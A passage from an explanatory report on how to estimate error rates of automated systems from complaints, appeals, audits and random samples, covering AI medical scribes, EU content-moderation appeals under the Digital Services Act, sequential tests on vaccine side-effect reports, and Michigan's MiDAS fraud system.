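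The researchers used software to group comments with similar meanings. They set aside 77 comments from groups that had little to do with safety, such as praise and feature requests, then regrouped the other 390.

| Subject of the comment | Comments | Share of the 390 |
|---|---|---|
| Drug names, doses and instructions | 72 | 18.5% |
| Sleep medicine | 67 | 17.2% |
| Wording, names and pronouns | 61 | 15.6% |
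| History, diagnosis and plan sections | 60 | 15.4% |
| Missing parts of discussions, for example about surgery | 59 | 15.1% |
| Statements attributed to the wrong person | 37 | 9.5% |
| Formatting | 34 | 8.7% |

Medication errors were the largest group. Doctors reported misspelled drug names, wrong doses and inadequate instructions for gradually reducing a medicine. A misspelled name counts the same as a wrong dose, although a wrong dose matters far more.

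The sleep category seems to come mostly from one sleep specialist who commented often. Some of the complaints were that the note lacked the sleep centre's phone number. The complaints don't show that the scribe is worse at sleep medicine than at cardiology, because the cardiologists may not have written in. A vendor that ranked its problems by number of complaints would still have put sleep medicine second. The researchers tried a simple correction for prolific commenters, but it didn't work. Counting how many different doctors report a fault would at least stop one person from creating a category.

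On its first attempt, the software also put 148 of the 467 comments, nearly a third, into a leftover group that clearly included safety problems. Anyone who read only the other groups would have missed those comments.

Dai and colleagues warn that a doctor may correct an error without reporting it, so a note that drew no complaint may still have contained errors. Correcting a dose takes seconds and protects the patient, while reporting the error takes longer and does nothing for that patient. A doctor who does report a wrong dose will normally also correct it before signing, so the comments mostly describe errors that never reached the record. They leave out the errors that doctors didn't notice, which are the ones that can hurt a patient.

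### An audit of three products

Counting all errors, including those doctors miss, requires comparing the notes with what people said. In August 2026, Fox and colleagues at Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI, did this for three commercial scribes, which they identify only as A, B and C.

The researchers ran the same 142 consultations through all three products. Fifty-seven were recordings of British clinicians with actors as patients, 45 were simulated American appointments, and the researchers wrote the other 40, most of them with details that scribes tend to get wrong. One product wrote two versions of each note, and the total came to 565 notes. The researchers had a transcript of every consultation to use as the ground truth for its notes.

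They used AI models to find the errors in two steps. First, Claude Opus 5 compared every note with its transcript twelve times. In each of eleven readings it looked for one kind of mistake, such as a wrong dose or a confusion of left and right, and in the twelfth it looked for anything else. The model proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to keep.

In the second step, Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each tried to refute all 5,898 findings, with instructions to reject a possible error if there was any defensible reason to do so. A third model decided when they disagreed. About one in ten findings (618) survived. Several readings often found the same mistake, so the researchers estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors. These appeared in 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%). The rate was 21.3% for Scribe A and just over 40% for each of the other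 two scribes.

Many of the errors were serious. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an allergy to aspirin. A hospital that relied on the note might withhold aspirin during a heart attack. In other notes, scribes recorded a skin cream as an antihistamine and halved a paracetamol dose of up to two tablets at a time. Two of the products recorded physical examinations for consultations held by telephone. When one patient's name was inaudible, a scribe recorded it as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug.

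Fox and colleagues then had two clinicians check samples of the findings. One, an author of the study, upheld 20 of 21. The other, who had no part in the study, upheld 12 of 12. The researchers had also mixed in 13 possible errors that the models had rejected, without identifying them, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be genuine errors. In total, the clinicians accepted 45 of 46 items. It is unclear from these samples whether nearly everything on the list was a real error or whether clinicians tend to agree when shown a supposed mistake.

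The 31.3% figure may also overestimate the rate in hospitals, where the scribe can often take the patient's name, sex and appointment date from the record. None of the three products had access to a record. Not counting the invented identities and dates, 24.8% of the notes still had at least one error.

### How the reviewer's standard changes the rate

The models rejected nine in ten possible errors because the researchers had told them to be strict. To measure how much this mattered, Fox and colleagues had Opus 5 judge 1,295 possible errors from 115 of the notes again under a lenient instruction. It told the model to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. The model, the notes and the transcripts stayed the same.

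| Reviewer and instruction | Possible errors accepted | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model to settle disagreements | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Between 28% and 97% of the same notes contain an error, depending on what the reviewer counts as one. Even with identical strict instructions, GPT-5.5 flagged twice as many notes as Opus 5. The lenient reviewer accepted everything the strict panel accepted, plus 889 more, so the two standards differ mostly in how small a fault must be to be ignored.

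The strict panel and the lenient reviewer differed most clearly on complaints about text under the wrong heading. The panel accepted 4.3% of these complaints, and the reviewer accepted 88.5%. A reviewer can reasonably ask either whether anyone could defend the note or whether it needs fixing. If a scribe files a symptom under "plan", the note will pass the first test but not the second.

Strict review is also more likely to confirm errors that are easy to prove. The panel accepted 32.2% of the supposed dose errors, which can be checked against the transcript. It accepted only 6.1% of the supposed omissions, because confirming one requires judging whether the missing fact belonged in the note. The researchers examined 40 rejected omissions and found that the panel had rejected 10 of them because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, where a doctor looking in the right section might never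 see it.

This helps to explain why published audits disagree. Fox and colleagues compare their audit with earlier ones in which people reviewed the notes. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in those audits and 23.1% in theirs. Differences between products account for some of that range, but how much is unknown. Results also vary widely for a single product. In one vendor's study, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the vendor's notes, while unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2%. Another vendor's error rate on a single set of notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when it counted reasonable inferences as supported by the transcript.

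A hospital that asks vendors for their error rates therefore needs to ask how they counted errors, because two products with rates of 6% and 24% could be equally good. Using one standard for all products helps, but the ranking can still depend on which standard is used. Under the lenient instruction, the gap between the three products in the share of possible errors accepted shrank from about 4.5-fold to 1.2-fold, and Scribes B and C swapped places in the ranking.

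The standard should depend on what the hospital wants to know. A strict count is better for proving to a vendor that a fault exists, because every item on the list has held up when challenged. A lenient count better shows how much editing doctors will have to do.

### How many errors the doctors reported

If the San Francisco notes had errors as often as the audited ones, about 15,700 of the 50,123 contained at least one. The doctors commented on 467, so even if every comment described a real error, they reported at most about 3% of the faulty notes. This is a rough estimate of the reporting rate in the complaint formula.

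The estimate is uncertain because the audit is, so the table repeats the calculation for several error rates. The 18% rate comes from a trial in which physicians assessed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes, and it counts only accidental omissions.

| Source of the assumed error rate | Notes with an error | Largest share the doctors could have reported |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided clinicians, one vendor's notes | 6.2% | 15% |
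| Physicians assessing their own notes, omissions only | 18% | 5.2% |
| Strict audit, without invented identities and dates | 24.8% | 3.8% |
| Strict audit, all errors | 31.3% | 3.0% |
| Lenient review | 96.5% | 1.0% |

The comparison is also uncertain because nobody outside the study knows whether Abridge's scribe was one of the three that Fox and colleagues audited. The hospital's doctors also used versions from 2024 and 2025, while the audit tested products from mid-2026. If scribes improved in between, the hospital's notes had more errors than estimated in the table, and the doctors reported a smaller share of them.

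The audit used simulated consultations, so its estimate could be too high or too low for real ones. Errors appeared in 43.4% of the notes from recordings with actors and about 17% of the notes from scenarios the researchers wrote. Natural speech may therefore be harder for scribes than scripted speech, and a real clinic is noisier still. But a scribe in a real clinic can often use the patient's record, which could reduce errors.

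Even with these doubts, the trial with 356 notes is useful for comparison. Physicians who assessed their own notes found an omission in 18% of them, and the researchers thought this was probably an undercount. In San Francisco, where commenting was optional, physicians commented on fewer than 1% of visits for any reason. The products and doctors were different, and people who are asked to look for errors read more carefully, but the gap is so wide that doctors probably see many more errors than they report.

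A hospital could close much of this gap by asking doctors to assess one in fifty of their notes, chosen at random. At the San Francisco hospital, that would have produced about 1,000 assessments. If doctors had found errors in 18% of those notes, the margin of sampling error would have been between two and three percentage points. Each of the sleep specialist's notes would have been as likely to be chosen as any other doctor's.

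The comments from 55 doctors could not show how common errors were, but they were still useful for finding out what kinds to look for. A later, more elaborate audit of other products found several of the same main faults. Medication errors were the largest category in both studies, and both found wrong names and pronouns and statements that the scribe had attributed to the wrong person.

### What one company did with its complaints

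Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, studied 107 comments that clinicians made over three months about Hyperscribe, a scribe from Canvas Medical, where several of the researchers work. Forty-two comments concerned entries that the scribe had failed to produce properly in the patient's chart, such as a plan only one sentence long. The controls were the subject of 22, while 18 said that notes were too wordy or too compressed, eight said that the scribe had confused the speakers, and 26 included praise. Some comments covered more than one subject.

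The team lists outcomes for only 19 of the comments. Six were improvements to the product. Seven were "customer education", meaning the company explained how to use the scribe or set it up. Four were requests to customise the notes and two were requests for new features. If those 19 are typical, about a third of complaints led to a fix and slightly more reflected a mistaken expectation or a wrong setting, though these proportions are rough because the sample is so small.

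Whether a complaint led to a fix depended largely on its type. One clinician wrote that the scribe had recorded a patient's account of her father's psychiatric problems as her own. The team traced this to vague instructions about speakers, rewrote them and switched to speech recognition that was better at telling voices apart. Such complaints then almost stopped. For complaints about length, the recorded outcomes were five explanations and two requests for customisation, with no fix. A single default can't satisfy both a doctor who wants a nearly complete account and one who wants three lines.

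Error reports fell from 78.6% of comments in September to 30.0% in December, while praise rose to 45.0%. The company takes this as a sign that its fixes worked, but the share of comments that report errors doesn't measure the error rate. The same shift would appear if annoyed clinicians stopped commenting, or if the company began asking for comments after a good release.

Canvas Medical also had a better test, in which 20 clinicians wrote scoring criteria for 823 cases and the team ran seven versions of the scribe on all of them. The first four versions differed in their instructions and data formats, but their median scores were all between 83.3% and 84.0%. The median rose to 94.7% when the team moved to newer underlying models.

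The fixes may still have been useful, since mixing up speakers in a few notes barely affects a median score, and a better pause button doesn't affect it at all. Several of the clinicians also found it hard to write criteria for treatment plans, one of the things users complained about most. The test took 919 hours of clinicians' time and about $25,000 in computing. Users' comments took far less time and money, and they led the company to faults that its scores might never have shown.

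### Ontario's test of 20 scribes

Ontario tested AI scribes before offering them to doctors. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, invited vendors to apply for a list from which doctors could buy scribes. Each vendor ran its product on the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals marked the notes. The Auditor General of Ontario later examined this process, and the resulting report, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), describes the markers' comments on the 20 vendors that the agency approved.

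All 20 AI note-takers produced inaccurate notes. Nine invented content that nobody on the recording had mentioned, such as a referral for therapy, a blood test or the finding "no masses found". Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen left out important details of the patient's mental health in at least one of their two notes.

The test found serious faults, but they could have little effect on whether a vendor was approved. Accuracy of the notes counted for 20 of 530 points, or about 4%, while a presence in Ontario counted for 30%. Vendors needed 371 points in total but no minimum score for accuracy, so a vendor that scored zero on accuracy could still qualify. The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy. Supply Ontario has rejected the auditor's advice to give accuracy and security more weight, but has agreed to set minimum scores in future.

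Two recordings were also too few to tell good scribes from bad ones. A scribe that invents something in a quarter of its notes will still produce two notes with nothing invented 56% of the time. Distinguishing that scribe from one that invents something in a tenth of its notes takes about 100 notes from each, by the formula in the section on Claude. The nine vendors that failed this part of the test may have been no worse than several of the eleven that passed.

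The vendors also produced the notes unsupervised and signed a statement that they had not edited them. A vendor could have run a recording several times and submitted the best note. A scribe that invents something in half of its notes has a 97% chance of producing at least one note with nothing invented in five attempts. The auditor has no evidence that any vendor did this, but recommended live demonstrations.

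Ontario's government replied that the errors had arisen only in testing. CHCH's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* quotes Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, as saying of the software, "That's not actually in operational use with doctors". But the auditor, Shelley Spence, pointed out that about 5,000 doctors were already using scribes, according to Futurism's *Doctors' AI Systems Are Hallucinating Nonexistent Medical Issues During Appointments With Patients*. The errors did come from test recordings, but the province went on to recommend the products that made them.

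Officials also said there had been no reports of patient harm linked to the roughly 5,000 physicians, according to a paraphrase in Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes*, a law firm's commentary. This is a much narrower claim than that the notes were accurate. The government would receive such a report only if a wrong note harmed a patient and somebody traced the injury to the note and the note to the scribe. Even doctors who had a comment box, in San Francisco, commented on fewer than one visit in a hundred.

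Critics of the audit argued more convincingly that the products were old. Will Falk, a consultant, said in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) that the tests dated from 2024 and that the auditor had not examined current use. Henry Li, an emergency physician who helped to build a scribe for doctors in Alberta, told Glauser that models had become much more accurate since then. The jump in Hyperscribe's scores supports him, but the three products that Fox and colleagues tested in 2026 still invented examinations and allergies. Nobody has run Ontario's two recordings through current versions, the simplest way to find out how much the approved scribes have improved.

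### Whether doctors catch the errors

The other reply to the auditor was that doctors review every note. Falk said that every serious deployment assumes this. CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing* reports that Crawford stressed that doctors make the final decisions on prescriptions. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, calls the inaccuracies a manageable risk if people review the notes and the government buys carefully.

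Doctors catch some errors. Nihal Haque, a geriatrician in Toronto, told Glauser that his scribe once recorded a patient from Iran as coming from Iraq, and another time wrote that a patient who had two drinks a week didn't drink. He corrected both immediately. But such examples can't show how often review works, because doctors can't report errors they didn't notice.

Ontario had issued guidelines telling doctors to check the notes, but it did not require the AI scribes to include a step where doctors confirmed that they had. The auditor recommended making this confirmation compulsory, and Supply Ontario agreed to find out whether that is feasible. A confirmation would make it clear who is responsible, but doctors could still tick the box without reading the note.

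Fox and colleagues counted the errors the scribes produced but did not measure how many a doctor would have caught before signing. Indirect evidence suggests that doctors would miss some. In the vendor study with two kinds of reviewer, unaided clinicians found errors in about a quarter as many notes as the automated reviewer did. Some of the automated reviewer's extra findings may have been false alarms, but the clinicians probably missed some real errors too. Clinicians also disagree about what an error is, and when ten of them judged whether errors flagged in notes were genuine, their agreement was only fair.

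Some errors are hard to spot by reading, because an invented date or a normal-looking examination can seem accurate. Omissions are even harder to spot, because the doctor has to remember what is missing, perhaps after seeing twenty other patients. AI checkers also struggle with omissions. In another study by Fox's team, AI judges were good at spotting content that a scribe had added or changed, but did little better than chance at spotting what it had left out. A method that first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the clean ones.

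Careful checking also uses up the time scribes are supposed to save. Glauser cites an American study of five medical centres in which scribes cut documentation time by 16 minutes for every eight hours of patient care. A doctor who sees 16 patients in those eight hours saves one minute per note, so one extra minute of checking per note would cancel the saving. Crawford's figure of five to seven hours saved a week would leave much more time for checking. Delegates at a British regulator's workshop also said that clinicians check less as a product proves reliable. Review may therefore be weakest when errors are rare and hard to spot.

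Doctors can use their review time better by reading selectively. Fox and colleagues suggest checking the allergies and medicines, any examination the note describes, the patient's identity if the record didn't supply it, and whether the note includes the diagnosis. They also suggest checking whether the note records a test or prescription as done when the doctor only proposed it. One scribe recorded a heart tracing as complete when the patient still had to book it.

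A hospital that keeps the drafts can also measure whether review works by comparing them with the signed versions to see what doctors change. Many of the changes will be stylistic, so somebody has to read a sample. Signing drafts unchanged within seconds is a sign that doctors aren't reading them.

To find out which errors the doctor misses, the hospital would have to audit signed notes against recordings of the consultations. Fox and colleagues spent about $530 on computing to find and verify the errors in their 565 notes, less than a dollar per note. With real patients, the same method would involve sending complete transcripts to two outside AI companies, so the hospital would first need data agreements with both.

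## Appeals against automated content removal in the European Union

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users a right to appeal when software on a social media platform removes their posts, and it requires the largest platforms to publish the outcomes of appeals. The removal has already taken effect by the time the author hears of it, so the author can only appeal, whereas a doctor can correct an AI scribe's note before it enters the record.

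Under the Digital Services Act, a platform must give users a reason when it removes or restricts what they posted, and must let them complain to it free of charge. If the complaint fails, the user can go to an independent dispute body. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also report how accurate their automated moderation is, and since July 2025 they have had to use a common template. Their reports therefore include both users' complaints and the company's own measurements as evidence about the same systems.

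### What three platforms reported

In the first two years of the Digital Services Act, platforms reversed almost 50 million (30%) of the 165 million decisions that users appealed, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The 30% covers only appealed decisions. For comparison, TikTok alone removed or restricted content about 259 million times in the second half of 2025.

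In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined the first reports to use the common template, which cover July to December 2025. Maynard tabulated the complaints from the same round of reports in a personal blog post, *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*.

| July to December 2025 | TikTok | YouTube | Snapchat |
|---|---|---|---|
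| Restrictions on the platform's own initiative | 258.7 million | 78.2 million, including 48.3 million on ads | 19.8 million |
| Complaints | 15.4 million | 7.0 million | 0.13 million |
| Share of complaints that led to a reversal | 46.2% | 9.6% | 11.8% |
| Reversals as a share of restrictions | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.08% |
| Precision of automated moderation | 97.6% | 86.4% for users' posts, 96.3% for ads | 94.0% |

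Precision is the share of the software's flagged items that the platform judged to have broken the rules. If TikTok's precision is 97.6%, then 2.4% of the items its software flagged did not break the rules. For users' posts on YouTube, the figure is 13.7%.

TikTok's decisions were almost five times as likely to be wrong as YouTube's, judging by reversals after complaints. But measured precision suggests that YouTube's software wrongly flagged users' posts nearly six times as often as TikTok's wrongly flagged content.

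YouTube's two figures can both be true. If 13.7% of its 30 million restrictions on users' posts were wrong, it made about 4.1 million mistakes. It reversed about 670,000 decisions, so appeals corrected at most a sixth of those mistakes, even if every reversal concerned a user's post.

TikTok's figures are harder to reconcile. A 2.4% error rate on 259 million restrictions gives 6.2 million mistakes, but TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions. Either some reversals concerned other decisions, such as those made by human moderators or before July, or the staff who checked the software's precision were more willing to call a removal correct than the staff who handled appeals. According to Global Dating Insights, the 97.6% is the share of automated decisions that TikTok confirmed on later checks, so the company judged its own decisions both in those checks and in the appeals.

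Accuracy, which platforms also have to report, is less useful than precision. YouTube's software classified 98.9% of users' posts correctly but caught only 0.15% of the posts that broke the rules, a share known as recall. The two figures are compatible, because if 1.1% of posts break the rules, software that never removes anything is right 98.9% of the time. Still, recall that low suggests that YouTube counted in some unusual way.

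The counts are unreliable. Platforms must also send a record of each restriction to a public database, which should match their reports. Trujillo and colleagues found 169 million restrictions by TikTok in the database but 259 million in its report. For users' posts on YouTube, they found 170,000 in the database but 30 million in the report. X recorded almost all its decisions in the database as made without automation, which the researchers consider implausible because X made them on the day the content appeared.

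The Act also requires precision figures for each official EU language. TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat gave them by country instead, and Pinterest gave no figures by language or country. Overall precision can be high even when precision in one language is low. If 1% of removals were in a language for which the software's precision was only 60%, TikTok's overall figure would fall by less than half a percentage point.

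Comparisons between years are also unreliable. TikTok (2025) reported removing about 27.8 million items in the EU in the first half of 2025, and Social Media Today gives about 104 million for the first half of 2026. The common template came into force between the two periods, so part of the rise may reflect a change in what TikTok counts. If the number of complaints had stayed the same, the increase in removals alone would have cut the complaint rate by almost three-quarters.

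The choice of denominator matters just as much. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram, but its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* puts all removals at less than 1% of content. If the true figures were just under those limits, about one removal in ten was wrong. Meta's wrongful-removal figure measures the chance that any given post is wrongly removed, but a user whose post has been removed needs to know what share of removals are mistakes.

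### What a count of reversals proves

Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts, the affected users appeal 2% of the removals, and the platform reverses 30% of those 20,000. If its reviewers judged every appeal correctly, they found 6,000 wrongful removals and 14,000 justified ones. Nobody has rechecked the other 980,000 removals.

The error rate is therefore at least 0.6%, which would be the true figure if every author whose post was wrongly removed had appealed. It could be as high as 98.6% if all 980,000 authors who did not appeal also had their posts wrongly removed. Neither extreme is believable, but the appeals provide no basis for choosing a figure between them. Using the 30% as the error rate assumes that the people who appealed were typical of everyone whose post was removed.

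The complaint formula in the first section can't narrow this range without the reporting rate, but a random sample can. If the platform draws 400 of the million removals at random, has people check them and finds 20 mistakes, the estimate is 5%. The margin is

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400) = 0.021

or about two percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 3% and 7%. That means somewhere between 30,000 and 70,000 wrongful removals. The 6,000 successful appeals would then account for roughly one mistake in eight.

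The number of removals hardly affects the margin of error, so 400 checks would work as well for 100 million removals as for one million. A platform would need 9,600 checks for a separate estimate in each of the EU's 24 official languages. For comparison, TikTok handled 15.4 million complaints in six months.

To draw such a sample, the platform has to keep the content it removes. Reviewers should not know what the software decided, or they will tend to agree with it. The sample must also include some removals that nobody appealed, since those make up nearly all removals. A sample of removals can't show how much harmful content the software left up. If one in 1,000 of the remaining posts breaks the rules, a random sample of 400 of those posts has a 67% chance of containing no violations.

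### Who appeals

People appeal a removal when they know about it, care enough to object and think they might win. All three depend on more than whether the removal was correct.

Financial stakes affect appeals. Maynard reports that among shopping platforms, SHEIN reversed 93.5% of the decisions that users appealed, Google Shopping 90.3% and Amazon 67.1%. A seller loses income every day that a listing is down and can often produce documents to show that the product is legitimate, while someone whose sarcastic comment is removed loses very little and may not think an appeal is worth ten minutes.

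Some people appeal even though they know they broke the rules, because complaining is free. The EU's Digital Services Act lets platforms suspend users who repeatedly file plainly unfounded complaints. The largest platforms reported about 1.65 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025, 1.52 million of them by YouTube. A large number of unfounded complaints may help explain why YouTube reversed so few decisions. But YouTube may equally be quick to call complaints unfounded, in which case the suspensions also keep some people with good cases from being heard.

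The appeals process can also discourage people from complaining. According to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, the Commission has provisionally found that Meta's ways of reporting illegal content and challenging decisions do not comply with the Digital Services Act. If users give up halfway through a form, the platform records fewer complaints, which makes its moderation look better.

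Few users take a dispute to an outside body. In the second half of 2025 they took 14,989, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms had decided. The bodies settled 7,770 of these, and 85.5% went against the platform. In the first half of the year, the European Commission counted just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and the bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they closed. The rise probably came from a change in the mix of platforms, bodies and cases, since moderation is unlikely to have become that much worse in six months.

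These figures mostly concern people who object to a removal. When a platform wrongly leaves a post up, the people harmed are not its authors, and they have to report the post before they can appeal. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers both kinds of dispute at one of the independent bodies, which handles cases from Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. Courthouse News reports that the centre examined more than 1,400 refusals to remove alleged hate speech in the year to March 2026 and overturned 70% of them. The share was 83% for TikTok and 58% for YouTube. These cases come only from people motivated enough to report a post and then take the refusal to an outside body, so they are weak evidence of how much hate speech the platforms miss overall.

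### Why a reversal can be wrong

The bounds above assumed that reviewers always decide appeals correctly. If one in ten of the 6,000 reversals was a mistake, only 5,400 of them corrected real errors. If one in ten of the 14,000 rejections was a mistake, another 1,400 errors went uncorrected.

Careful reviewers can disagree. Whether a joke about a nationality counts as hate speech, for example, depends on the wording of the rule, the country and who is telling the joke. An appeal may also bring new information, such as a licence to use a piece of music. In that case, the removal was reasonable given the information the software had. A reversal alone doesn't show whether the software misclassified the post or had no record of the licence. Engineers can fix misclassification by training the software, but to avoid removing licensed music they would have to ask users for documents earlier.

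A platform's reviewers work for it and apply its own rules, and either fact could make them too lenient towards its software. An overloaded team could also make the opposite mistake and restore posts just to clear the queue. Social Media Today reports that TikTok had 3,738 human moderators for the EU in mid-2026, down from 6,354 in October 2024.

The independent bodies have less reason to favour the platform, but the platforms don't always accept their judgment. The DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* cites checks by one body, User Rights, which found that platforms ended up treating the content as it had recommended in 64.9% of cases overall, nearly 90% at TikTok and about 13% at Meta. When Meta and User Rights disagree about a post, there is no agreed ground truth to show which is right.

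Checking a sample of removals has the same difficulty, because somebody has to decide whether each one was a mistake. The platform can at least measure how often reviewers disagree by giving the same 400 posts to two reviewers who don't confer. If they disagree about 40 posts, their 10% disagreement rate is larger than an error rate of 5%, and the platform needs to clarify its rule before enlarging the sample.

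### Testing reports as they arrive

Even when reports can't give an error rate, they may show that a system treats one group worse than others. The first section described how Dai and colleagues infer this from a group's share of the complaints. Their paper also gives a test for finding such a group while reports are still coming in.

For each group, the administrator needs its share of the system's users and a tolerance, *β*. If *β* is 2, the test raises an alarm only when there is strong evidence that the group's share of the reports is more than twice its share of the users.

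An ordinary significance test isn't suitable for this because it is designed for one look at the data. An administrator who repeats it every morning will eventually get a false alarm by chance. Dai and colleagues therefore use tests that allow for any number of looks. The version that performed best overall works like a series of bets.

If young men make up 5% of the people who received a vaccine and *β* is 2, the limit is 10% of the reports. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that each new report will come from a young man. At the largest stake the method allows, the gambler's money grows by 90% when it does and shrinks by 10% when it doesn't. If young men file exactly 10% of the reports, the gambler breaks even on average, because 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.

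In a fair game, the chance that a gambler's $1 ever grows to $290 is at most 1 in 290, however long the game lasts. An administrator who assigns a gambler to each of 29 groups and raises an alarm when any of them reaches $290 therefore has at most a 10% chance of ever raising a false alarm. If young men really file 40% of the reports, their gambler reaches $290 after about 30 reports. The actual method starts with a small stake and adjusts it after each report.

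The researchers tried this on real reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The reports came from VAERS, the American database where patients can report side effects and where doctors and manufacturers must report some of them. The reports were divided into 29 groups by age and sex. With *β* at 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May, two days before regulators extended the vaccine to children aged 12 to 15. With *β* at 3, it flagged the young men on 5 April.

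By then, doctors had described individual cases, and later studies confirmed that young men faced the greatest risk. The test might have identified this group earlier and with less data. But the researchers knew the answer in advance and chose to study myocarditis because of those early cases. Monitoring every possible side effect at once would have required a stricter threshold, and therefore more reports.

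The conclusion also depends on several assumptions:

- The administrator knows each group's share of the vaccinated. American records gave vaccinations by age and by sex but not by both together, so the researchers multiplied the two, as if men and women were equally likely to be vaccinated at every age.
- No group files mistaken reports at more than *β* times the rate at which the whole population files reports of any kind. With *β* at 2, mistaken reports alone then can't push a group past twice its share, so a group that passes it must include some real cases.
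- Reports arrive independently of one another and from an unchanging mix of people. The researchers say that the method can do without this condition, which was doubtful in early 2021, when vaccination was spreading from older people to younger ones.

The second assumption matters most because nobody can check it from the reports. If newspapers had told young men to watch for chest pain, many worried young men with nothing wrong might have filed reports. This is less of a concern for myocarditis than for headaches, since a doctor has usually made the diagnosis. Even when the assumptions hold, a flag shows only that a group is over-represented among the people who fell ill after the vaccine. It doesn't give a rate per million doses or establish that the vaccine caused the illness.

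Dai and colleagues simulated what would happen if mortgage applicants could report refusals, using 183,000 applications that three large American lenders had refused in 2019. They used a betting test to find groups in which financially healthy applicants were refused unusually often. With 115 groups and *β* at 1.2, the test needed 638 reports on average to flag a group when healthier applicants were the most likely to report. The first group it flagged had a rate of such refusals 1.70 times the average. When the least healthy applicants were the most likely to report, the test flagged a group sooner, after 403 reports, and that group's rate was 1.65 times the average.

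A faster but less rigorous version of the test did worse. With *β* at 1.6 and the least healthy applicants reporting most, the first group it flagged had a rate of harm only 1.05 times the average, so it had mainly found people who complain more. Raising *β* can also require a large number of reports. At 1.8, with the healthier applicants reporting most, the betting test needed more than 16,000.

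A platform could apply the same test to appeals, for example by comparing each language's share of successful appeals with a baseline of its share of removals. If Latvian posts made up 1% of removals but consistently made up 3% of successful appeals, engineers would know to draw their next random sample from Latvian posts.

### Collecting reports to find a pattern

Appeals under the DSA settle individual cases. Dai and colleagues propose aggregated individual reporting, in which organisations collect reports to judge a system as a whole. People affected by a particular system report bad experiences with it. An administrator decides beforehand what pattern would lead to action and combines the reports as they come in.

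Dai and colleagues compare two American databases to show why the last step matters. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to that bank, which has to answer it. Researchers have found worrying trends in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no new enforcement or legislation that resulted. Officials who run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) look for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine, rather than trying to resolve individual cases, and have found several that way.

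The appeals process for content removal resembles the bank database in that TikTok can reverse 7.1 million decisions one by one without checking whether the same faulty rule caused half of them.

The administrator could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outsider such as a charity or regulator. A developer can undo a bad update the same day, but can also ignore the reports or withhold the findings. An outsider has to rely on publicity or the courts. In 2020 and 2021 Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, collected reports of YouTube recommendations that users regretted watching, and found that people who didn't speak English fared worst. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed anything. Drivers for ride-hailing firms had more success with a tool called FairFare, which pooled their pay records and led to legislation.

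Dai and colleagues concede that angry crowds can flood a reporting system, that many people won't know it exists, and that outside projects often close when their funding runs out. A browser extension that checked Uber drivers' pay has already disappeared. They don't claim to know whether such a system will work for AI, since there are hardly any public examples to study.

The proposal is strongest for faults that nobody had thought to look for. A random sample can then measure how common they are.

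### Michigan's fraud accusations

Between October 2013 and August 2015, the US state of Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to accuse tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud. The software followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, but the state relied on it much as platforms rely on automated moderation. A review of past cases, rather than the appeals, revealed the fault.

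MiDAS compared what people said when claiming benefits with what their employers reported paying them. Employers reported pay by the quarter, and the software could spread it evenly over all 13 weeks. A person who earned $6,500 in six weeks, lost the job and then honestly claimed benefits would appear to have earned $500 a week throughout, including the seven weeks on benefits. The software then sent a questionnaire. If the person didn't answer within about ten days, the software could record a finding of fraud without a staff member looking at the case.

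People had to repay the benefits in question, plus interest and a penalty of four times the benefits. The state took the money from their wages and tax refunds.

People had 30 days to appeal, but many did not know that they had been accused. The agency sent notices to accounts on its website, which people had stopped checking once they found work, and the software reviewed claims that were several years old. Some people first learned of the accusation after the deadline, when their tax refund didn't arrive. Those who did see a notice found little explanation of what they had done wrong, and a state audit found that most calls to the agency's help line went unanswered.

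The agency therefore received few appeals relative to its mistakes. The software treated a failure to reply as a sign of guilt, although the most common reason may have been that the person had not read the message. Each successful appeal cleared one person but did not change the rule.

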